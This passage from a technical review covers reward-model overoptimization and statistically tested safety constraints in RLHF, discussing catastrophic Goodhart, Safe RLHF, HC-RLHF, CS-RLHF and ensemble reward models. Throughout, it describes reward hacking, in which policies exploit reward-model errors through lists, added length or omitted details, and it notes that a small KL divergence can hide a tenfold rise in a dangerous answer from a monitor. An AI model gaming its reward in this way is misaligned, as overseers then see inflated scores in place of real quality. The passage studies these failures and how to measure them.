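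| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO were practically equal at their best settings, but χPO tolerated bad settings under which DPO collapsed. Part of this advantage comes from the stronger penalty that χPO applies at the same $\beta$, which kept its policy closer to the reference model. The experiment is small and compares χPO only with DPO, not with an ensemble.

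Keeping the policy near the reference model protects against reward-model errors on answers that the reference model rarely gives, but it can't correct a reward model that is wrong about common answers. The protection also depends on the reward model's training data covering the reference model's answers, as it should if the comparisons came from that model. If they came from elsewhere, staying near the reference model may not keep the policy near the training data. This is one reason for alternatives such as behaviour-supported regularization, which ties the policy to that data.

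### Large errors at a small divergence

The main objection to the KL penalty is that rare answers are too cheap. Suppose that training raises the probability of one answer from 0.000001 to 0.01 and scales the others down to make room. The divergence is

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

If the reward model overstates the score of this answer by 1,000, the average score rises by 10, while the other 99% of answers are as good as before. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same KL divergence could have raised the average score by at most 0.4. The chi-squared divergence of the change is about 50, roughly 600 times the KL divergence. For a safety constraint, the 1% may matter more than the average. If the answer is dangerous, the policy now gives it 10,000 times as often, yet the KL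 divergence would show almost no change to someone monitoring it alone.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this can happen without limit if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. They construct a policy that gives a total probability of $c/t$ to the answers that score above $t$, which raises the average score by at least about $c$. As $t$ increases, the policy gives such answers less often, and if the scores are heavy-tailed, its divergence from the reference model falls to zero.

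The table shows the construction with $c = 10$ for two distributions of scores. In the heavy-tailed one, the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and in the light-tailed one it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of scoring above $t$ | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

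With the light tail, looking for more extreme answers doesn't help, because they become rare as fast as their scores rise. Gaining 10 points in this case would take at least 7.6 nats.

Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation does not improve true quality. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost zero divergence from the reference model is about as good as that model, however high its score.

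The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. With a fixed $\beta$, training maximizes the score minus $\beta$ times the divergence. In the example of the single exploited answer, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives that answer practically every time, because doing so adds 1,000 points to the score and only 13.8 nats to the divergence. $\beta$ would have to be about 108 for the best policy to give that answer only 1% of the time. The low-divergence policies matter more when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting $\beta$ to hold it at a target, because exploiting the reward model's extreme errors then raises the score most for the limited divergence available.

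Kwa and colleagues expect true quality to end up near its starting level in that case. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits are extreme enough, a policy that makes them more extreme scores higher if it gives up some ordinary quality to do so than if it exploits less often. The argument is informal, and they add that with a fixed $\beta$ the score and the divergence will more likely both grow, which could still improve true quality.

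### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues' measurements mostly suggest that reward-model scores don't have heavy tails. In 2024 they tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model had written. The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but a policy that starts from a chat model rarely writes random strings.

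Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text with an algorithm designed to find adversarial prompts. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raise the average score by only 0.019. (The paper reports 0.026, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) A policy could gain far more at the same divergence by choosing among ordinary answers.

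The evidence covers two small reward models and one search method. Kwa and colleagues point out that there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible token sequences, far too many to search in full, so a much better exploit could exist. They also measured the tails of the scores, not the tails of the errors, though light-tailed scores would be unusual if the errors were heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors like these are independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided quality has no upper bound. Yet Gao and colleagues had found that quality fell as optimisation continued. This is probably because errors and quality are not independent. Features that inflate a score, such as excessive length, can also make an answer worse.

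Dependence can spoil the result even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model errs only on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors. Stronger selection can't push average quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues, whose example this is, give the limit as 0, but it works out as 1.)

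Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically, using selection by a score threshold $m$ instead of a KL penalty. If quality $G$ and error $\xi$ are jointly normal with covariance $c$, the average quality of the selected answers approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2c}\; m.$$

When the covariance $c$ is 0, this fraction equals the share of the improvement that Gao and colleagues calculated. With variances of 4 for quality and 1 for error, the fraction is 0.8 when $c = 0$, 0.69 when $c = 1.5$ and 1.25 when $c = -1.5$. Quality rises in all three cases, and Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome for normal distributions.

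That conclusion depends on their assumption that quality varies more than error. If quality has variance 1, error has variance 4, and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so stronger selection makes the answers worse. Normally distributed errors can therefore produce overoptimization, even without a heavy tail, if they are large and mostly inflate the scores of bad answers.

When errors are heavy-tailed, dependence between error and quality can do more damage than Kwa and colleagues' result suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had earlier found that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur on the worst answers, and strong selection lowers average quality from 1 towards 0, the lowest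 possible value. In their example, a thinner tail is not always safer. With a threshold of 10, average quality is about 0.01 for one version of the error and about 0.001 for a version with a thinner tail. Because the relationship between error and quality is artificial, the example shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

Readers of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned its assumption that quality has a lighter tail than error. One commenter expects both to be extremely heavy-tailed, to a similar degree, and argues that without independence almost any outcome is possible. Another reply accepts that errors won't be independent of quality, but concludes that the result would then depend on how good the most overrated outcomes happen to be, which is a poor reason to maximise a fixed, heavy-tailed reward.

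Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by bounding the reward. If no answer can score more than 5 points above the average, giving one exploited answer 1% of the time adds at most 0.05 to the average score. Using the lowest score in an ensemble would also remove the gain if at least one member scored the answer correctly. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the low quantiles of the reward distribution when its tails are heavy. Bounding the reward causes problems when extreme outcomes are real. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading program with heavy-tailed profits would learn to ignore very large gains and losses if developers clipped its reward.

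For current language models, dependence between the reward model's error and an answer's true quality is a better-supported concern than heavy-tailed error. A KL penalty slows the policy's movement away from the reference model, whether towards good answers or overrated ones. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

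### Whether caution can backfire later

Some developers train a policy offline with DPO and then online against a reward model. In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained more cautiously offline exploited the reward model more online. If this is right, a strong KL penalty could make a policy less safe to train further.

They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on a dataset of general preference comparisons, using DPO with three values of $\beta$. Each version then practised school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the researchers measured true performance as the share of correct final answers. They defined the gap at training step $t$ as

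$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \frac{\text{proxy score at } t}{|\text{starting proxy score}| + \epsilon} - \frac{\text{accuracy at } t}{\text{starting accuracy} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The cumulative gap adds up the positive values of $\mathcal{G}$ over the run and ignores the negative ones.

| Offline $\beta$ | Cumulative gap | Average disagreement of the reward models |
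|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's answers less varied, which makes the reward models disagree more about those answers, and that online training then exploits the disagreement.

The statistics are weaker than the paper claims. It reports a rank correlation of 1.0 between $\beta$ and the cumulative gap, with $p < 0.05$. But three results can fall in only six orders, each equally likely by chance, so the smallest possible $p$-value is about 0.17, or 0.33 for a two-sided test. The paper recommends that benchmarks of this kind report at least three random seeds, but it gives no repeated runs or error bars itself. It also fits a three-parameter curve to the three points and derives an optimal $\beta$ from it, though Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that such a curve fits by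 construction.

The experiment also changes the starting checkpoint and the strength of the online penalty together. The penalty's weight is proportional to the offline $\beta$, so its base weight was 7.7 times as large for the most cautious version as for the least cautious one. A stronger penalty could slow the improvement in accuracy, which would widen the gap even if the policy exploited the reward models no more than before.

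The gap is hard to interpret. It was negative for most of training, and for the lowest $\beta$ it reached about −3 million. The paper takes a negative gap to mean that the proxy overestimates performance, but by its own formula a negative gap means that accuracy has grown more than the proxy score, relative to where each started. The huge value probably comes from dividing by a starting accuracy of zero. If $\epsilon$ is about 0.00000012, as the paper's notation implies, a rise in accuracy from zero to 36% would produce a gap of −3 million. The run that looks most erratic may have learned to solve problems, which the cumulative gap does not count as an improvement.

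The measurements give little support to the proposed causes either. The three versions began online training with nearly the same entropy (a measure of how varied their output is), 0.81 to 0.82. The most cautious version's entropy then rose slightly during training, although the paper's text describes a collapse. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other versions' answers were, as expected from the usual argument for caution. Disagreement did increase with $\beta$, but mostly between the low and middle values, whereas the cumulative gap grew mostly between the middle and high ones.

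The paper claims that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but its proof ends with a derivative showing that entropy rises. One might expect a rise from the formula for the best policy, because a larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of differences in reward and keeps the policy closer to the reference model. But a rise is guaranteed only if the reference model gives every answer the same probability. Otherwise, entropy can rise or fall.

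The three runs are therefore weak evidence that offline caution increases exploitation, but a policy trained cautiously on one set of preferences could still plausibly exploit a reward model that scores something else. To test this, researchers would need to give every checkpoint the same online penalty, repeat each run with several seeds, and report accuracy and proxy scores without dividing them by their starting values.

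## Why test a learned constraint statistically

A KL penalty limits how far a language model moves from its reference model, but not how harmful its answers can be. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) adds a limit on the average harm score assigned by a separate cost model. The developer still has to check whether the finished model meets that limit, and the scores collected during training are poor evidence of this.

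### A limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. The cost model learned from comparisons and from these labels, which fix its zero. The multiplier follows the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat J_C - d),$$

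where $\hat J_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's scores for the policy's recent answers. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost 5 above the limit, the multiplier rises to 1.22.

The researchers ran this procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, annotators labelled answers from the current model, and from the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Because people made these judgments, errors in the cost model can't have made the result look better than it was. The fresh labels probably contributed to the drop, because researchers used them to retrain the cost model on the kind of answers the policy was now writing. The moving multiplier also did better than seven fixed cost weights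 ranging from 0.01 to 100.

A limit on average cost still allows severe violations, and it does so more easily in Safe RLHF than in robot control. A robot's costs are usually zero or higher, so nothing offsets a crash. Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +15, the average is −0.3, which meets a limit of 0. If training then lowers the cost of the harmless answers to −4, up to 21% of answers can be harmful without exceeding the limit, compared with 12% before.

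Meeting the limit on training samples proves little even about the average. The moving average mixes scores from several versions of the policy, and training has adjusted the policy to score well on these same prompts. Choosing between checkpoints adds more bias. For example, suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true average cost of 0.02, just over a limit of 0, and a developer measures each on 1,000 prompts. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the measurement errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured averages will be about −0.04, and a developer who keeps that checkpoint will wrongly believe it meets the limit.

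### Training with a margin, then testing

The remedy in Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, is to set some prompts aside before training and use them only to accept or reject the finished model. The method, HC-RLHF, first trains the policy under a stricter constraint than the real one:

$$\hat\mu_C + K\,\hat s_C \le d, \qquad K = \frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2\,t_m}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

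Here $\hat\mu_C$ and $\hat s_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost scores, $B$ is the number of answers in a training batch, and $m$ is the number of prompts set aside. The factors $t_B$ and $t_m$ come from Student's t distribution and are about 1.65 at 95% confidence. With a batch of 64 and 4,000 prompts set aside, $K$ is about 0.89, so a policy whose cost scores have a standard deviation of 1 must average −0.89 or lower to satisfy a limit of 0. Nearly all of this margin comes from the small batch.

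The constraint resembles the ensemble bound on cost, $\mu + k\sigma$, but $\hat s_C$ measures how much one cost model's scores vary from answer to answer, while $\sigma$ measures how much several critics disagree.

The margin carries no guarantee and only makes it likelier that the model will pass the test. For the test, the finished model answers each of the $m$ prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the developer computes an upper confidence bound from their mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$:

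$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

If $U \le d$, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer may fall back on the base model.

Suppose the mean cost is −0.05, the standard deviation is 1, the limit is 0 and the developer wants 95% confidence.

| Prompts set aside | Margin | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.052 | +0.002 | Reject |
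| 4,000 | 0.026 | −0.024 | Accept |

The larger test mainly makes good models more likely to pass. A model whose true average is −0.05 passes about 47% of the time with 1,000 prompts and 94% of the time with 4,000. A model exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time in both cases.

By the theorem, the whole procedure returns a model over the limit with probability at most $\delta$, which is 5% here. This does not mean that 95% of accepted models meet the limit. If a training method always produced models slightly over the limit, up to 5% of them would pass, and all of those would violate it. The risk also grows with repeated attempts. A developer who retrains after each rejection and tests ten times, on fresh prompts each time, could have a 40% chance of accepting a model over the limit. Reusing the same prompts is worse, because the developer's choices then depend on the test data and the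 theorem no longer applies.

The t-test also assumes that the sample mean is roughly normal. This is reasonable for large samples of ordinary scores, but rare, severe harms can make it false. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a harm score of 1,000 and the rest average −0.05, with a standard deviation of 1. The true average is about +0.05, which is over the limit. But a sample of 4,000 prompts produces no such answer 67% of the time, and the test accepts the model in more than 60% of cases instead of 5%. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which requires only that the scores have a known range. It is much stricter. For 4,000 prompts and scores between −10 and 10, the margin grows from 0.026 to 0.39.

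The experiments used three small open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model, at 90% confidence and with 1,000 training examples, none of the returned models exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. No failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% allowed by the guarantee. But all 30 candidates passed the test, so the trials don't show that it can catch an unsafe model.

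A second experiment trained Llama 3.2-3B under five limits, using 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Each method had only one run per limit. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful on 46 of 100 new prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29. It also judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful, 55 to 30. This comparison is modest evidence, but it uses a judge other than the cost model.

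HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe-or-harmful labels that Dai and colleagues used, so the costs have no fixed zero and the limit on them is less meaningful.

### Sampling error and cost-model error

The average over the test prompts can differ from the true average harm for two separate reasons:

$$J_C^{\text{true}} - \bar c = \underbrace{\bigl(J_C^{\text{learned}} - \bar c\bigr)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\bigl(J_C^{\text{true}} - J_C^{\text{learned}}\bigr)}_{\text{cost-model error}}.$$

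The test bounds sampling error, which comes from scoring only some of the prompts and shrinks with the square root of the number scored. It doesn't bound cost-model error, which comes from the cost model scoring answers wrongly. If the cost model in the example understates true cost by 0.1 on average, the model accepted with 4,000 prompts has a true mean cost of +0.05. With a million prompts, the bound would be −0.048, and the developer would accept the same unsafe model with more confidence.

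Published accuracy figures don't show how large this error is. On data pooled from all three rounds, Dai and colleagues' cost model matched the safety labels 85.83% of the time and the rankings 70.44% of the time. Random mistakes partly cancel in an average, so a model with that accuracy could have almost no net bias. But training the policy favours answers whose cost the model understates, which makes the errors less likely to cancel.

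Accuracy can also collapse on other prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of the system's answers to 1,000 prompts as safe, though human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. The cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" even in refusals. Because these errors are overly cautious, a limit on the model's average score would mostly make answers less helpful. The same sensitivity to keywords could also let through a harmful answer that avoids them.

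A guarantee about true cost needs further assumptions or data. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, set their limit on an unknown true cost. They assume that annotators' harm comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model for that cost, and they derive a bound on how far the trained policy can exceed the limit. The bound depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. To remove this dependence, they add a version that seeks out poorly covered answers and collects new comparisons on them.

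A developer can also run the test on human verdicts instead of cost-model scores. If reviewers find no harm in 299 randomly sampled answers, the harmful share is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the reviewers are right. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 sampled answers with none harmful, which is too much labelling for every checkpoint but practical for a final check. Other evidence from outside the cost model, such as the bounded two-anchor certificate discussed later, also addresses the cost model's errors.

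### A fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a constant. The method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

so cost matters only while the average is over the limit. The guarantee follows from a short argument. The best policy that meets the limit pays no penalty, so the policy that maximises this objective must do at least as well after its own penalty. It can therefore exceed the limit only if the extra reward covers the penalty. If average rewards can differ by at most 10 and $\lambda$ is 100, the excess is at most 0.1.

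The paper assumes rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and sets $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ to keep the excess to at most $\epsilon$. Rewards in that range can differ by $2R_{\max}$, so the bound on $\lambda$ would have to be twice as large. The stated bound is enough if rewards are never negative.

"Certifiable" here refers to the average learned cost of the policy that exactly maximises the objective. PPO may not find that policy, and the experiments use a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by trial, not derived from $R_{\max}$. The theorem therefore does not certify the trained models or any single answer, and it does not account for sampling error or errors in the cost model.

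The cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so harmless answers can't offset harmful ones with negative costs, as they can in Safe RLHF. If the average score is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of answers can score 0.5 or higher. The classifier still makes substantial errors. Of 898 CS-RLHF answers that it marked as safe, human reviewers judged 56 (6.2%) unsafe.

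On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. CS-RLHF's own cost model scored the answers, which favours the policy trained against it. The gap was smaller in human comparisons. Over 1,172 prompts, people judged CS-RLHF's answers less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. They preferred CS-RLHF's answers for helpfulness 602 times and Safe RLHF's 503 times. CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons don't show which change helped.

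### Limits on the whole distribution

HC-RLHF and CS-RLHF both keep the average limit and its tolerance of rare severe harms. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the full range of costs instead. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the policy's answers stay at or below. The ideal is that $Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, so that the trained policy is no worse than the reference model among its mildest answers, its typical ones or its worst. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), trains with a looser constraint:

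$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\bigr)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ can emphasise the costliest answers.

RAD's looser constraint counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose nine in ten of the reference model's answers cost 0 and the tenth costs 5, while the trained policy's answers cost −12 and 50. With equal weights, the left side of the constraint is $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, which satisfies $\kappa = 10$ even though the cost of the worst answers has risen from 5 to 50. A Safe RLHF limit set 10 below the reference model's average would reject this policy, because its average has fallen by only 6.3. With equal weights, RAD's constraint is the weaker of the two, because any policy that lowers the average by $\kappa$ satisfies it, but the reverse doesn't hold. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth of answers would reject the policy.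 Chittepu and colleagues prove a full reduction of $\kappa$ in the weighted cost only for policies that are nowhere worse than the reference, and they report that the deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training.

They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights and three random seeds. The cost model, trained on comparisons alone as in HC-RLHF, gave the starting model an average cost of about 0. A limit of 0 would only require that training not make the model more harmful on average, so they set Safe RLHF's limit at −10 to match $\kappa$. By the cost model's own scores, 55% of the starting model's answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 88% to 97% for the versions of RAD. The version based only on the worst answers reached 97%. As intended, it had a lower cost among its worst answers than Safe RLHF, in exchange for a higher average cost.

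The results on unfamiliar prompts come from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| RAD weights | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Worst answers only | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising as a power of $q$ | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

The third version has the clearest lead because its win and loss rates varied by only 2 to 3 points between seeds. The rates for the first two varied by 7 to 8 points, which is larger than the difference. RAD's theorem applies to the learned costs, and the method has no held-out test, so it certifies less about a particular trained model than HC-RLHF does.

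### Applying the limit at generation time

A developer can also apply the constraint when choosing among a model's answers, without changing the model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with LARA, which gives each candidate answer the score $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is its reward and $c$ is its cost. If one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, the first scores higher at $\lambda = 0$, but the second scores higher at $\lambda = 0.6$, by 2.6 to 1.8.

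To set $\lambda$, the developer samples several answers from the reference model for each prompt in a small set. For any $\lambda$, the best KL-penalised policy reweights those answers by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. Its average cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a binary search finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit.

The guarantee covers only the error in $\lambda$, and it is very loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, $\beta = 1$ and a search range from 0 to 2, one term of the bound is about $82{,}000/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ sampled answers per prompt. Lowering that term to 0.1 would take about 670 billion answers per prompt. The experiments are more reassuring. With best-of-n sampling on held-out prompts, the average learned cost was over the limit when $\lambda$ was below its calibrated value and under the limit when $\lambda$ was above it. Chittepu and colleagues call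 the calibrated $\lambda$ a heuristic for methods that steer the model word by word, and they warn that it may not suit prompts unlike those used to set it. As a precaution, they suggest repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher values, though they don't analyse this.

On 1,024 test prompts, separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models scored best-of-n with the calibrated $\lambda$ as the best balance of reward and cost among the generation-time methods, though Safe RLHF did better. But GPT-4o-mini gave best-of-n's answers nearly the same harmlessness ratings whether $\lambda$ was zero, calibrated or much higher. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's judging. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the 7-billion-parameter models, so it may have been rating general quality. Another possible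 explanation is that raising $\lambda$ lowers the scores of cost models trained on closely related data without making the answers much safer. Human ratings of the same answers could distinguish between these explanations.

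## Whether ensemble members make the same errors

Cost models trained on closely related data can make the same mistakes, and so can the members of an ensemble. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement helps only if some members score an answer correctly when others overrate it. Coste and colleagues found that a conservative rule and a small KL penalty together prevented overoptimization, which suggested that this usually happens. A group at Google tested ensembles on human preferences soon afterwards and was less optimistic, because the ensemble overrated some exploits as much as its members did.

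### Similar accuracy, different scores

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues varied both the pretraining and the fine-tuning of ensemble members in *Helping or Herding?* (2023, revised 2024). They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each of the five runs used a different random seed, which changed the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising articles without contradicting them.

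The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones predicted people's preferences between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on summaries that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries an average of 2.63, or 89% of the gain, and models from other runs gave them 2.35, or 76% of the gain. A reward model is therefore a weaker check on another one if both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Models from different runs didn't agree more as they got larger, since the equivalent figure for the smallest models was 80%.

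Two reward models' scores can differ by an offset that is constant within a prompt but can change from one prompt to another, so subtracting one overall average doesn't remove it. To combine the scores despite this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two responses' scores in each training pair towards zero.

They then compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretraining run, while each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from a different one. The table shows how often the summary with the highest mean score, out of 64 for a Reddit post, beat a summary from the unoptimised policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model.

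| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every model size, varying the pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. But this is expensive, because a developer has to pretrain five language models to get five reward models. The rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller models on summaries.

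Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-64 sampling does. The researchers trained policies at several KL weights, and the next table gives the larger reward model's average score for their summaries.

| Size of each reward model | KL weight | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
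| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse in all three setups, so even the pretrain ensemble allowed overoptimization. With the middle size, a weaker penalty improved the summaries only for the pretrain ensemble. With the largest, it improved them in all three setups, and the two ensembles performed equally well. Different pretraining seems to have mattered most when the reward models were useful but still easy to exploit, though these are single figures for one task.

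The judge in both tables was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still beat single models, but the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the reference model.

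### Exploits that survive the ensemble

To find out what the policies had learned, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for features of the output that changed dramatically during training. They examined policies trained on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models and found five such changes.

In the dialogue task, about half of the answers ended up as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. In the task that rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict its source, and every reward model had learned to score such summaries higher. Ensembles improved results only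 slightly on that task, and varying the pretraining made almost no difference.

These exploits have different origins. The bias toward length had some basis in the data, because people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly amplified that preference. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes a more extreme case, in which an earlier project collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries and ended up with a model that just copied the opening sentences. That project's researchers blamed time pressure on the labellers, who had preferred copied text because they could quickly accept it as accurate. Even in an ensemble of a hundred reward models trained on those labels, every member would learn to score copying highly.

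The preference for lists is harder to trace to the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way once the policy moves far from the training examples. Ensembles are known to estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but to underestimate it for unfamiliar inputs. The members here also share an architecture and a pretraining method, which a new random seed doesn't change.

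The ensemble members may not have agreed about lists. Only three of the five produced policies that reached the 50% rate when each was used alone for training. If the other two gave lists lower scores, using the ensemble's minimum might have limited the exploit, but the published analysis of exploits covers only the mean.

Coste and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion partly because the same gold model labelled their training pairs and measured true quality. If that model had overrated long answers, the reward models would have learned the same bias, and the evaluation would have scored longer answers as better. Such an experiment can't detect a shared error that comes from biased labels. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random doesn't change this, because random flips aren't tied to length or any other feature that all five models could learn to overvalue.

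Eisenstein and colleagues also optimized their policies more thoroughly, training roughly to convergence at each KL weight, whereas Coste and colleagues measured the score and divergence as a single run progressed. A policy partway through a run may not yet produce the highest-scoring answers available at that divergence from the reference model.

The two experiments' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. In both, ensembles beat single reward models but were insufficient without a KL penalty. The human data also provide evidence that the remaining errors include specific habits that all or most members reward.

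### Whether disagreement predicts error

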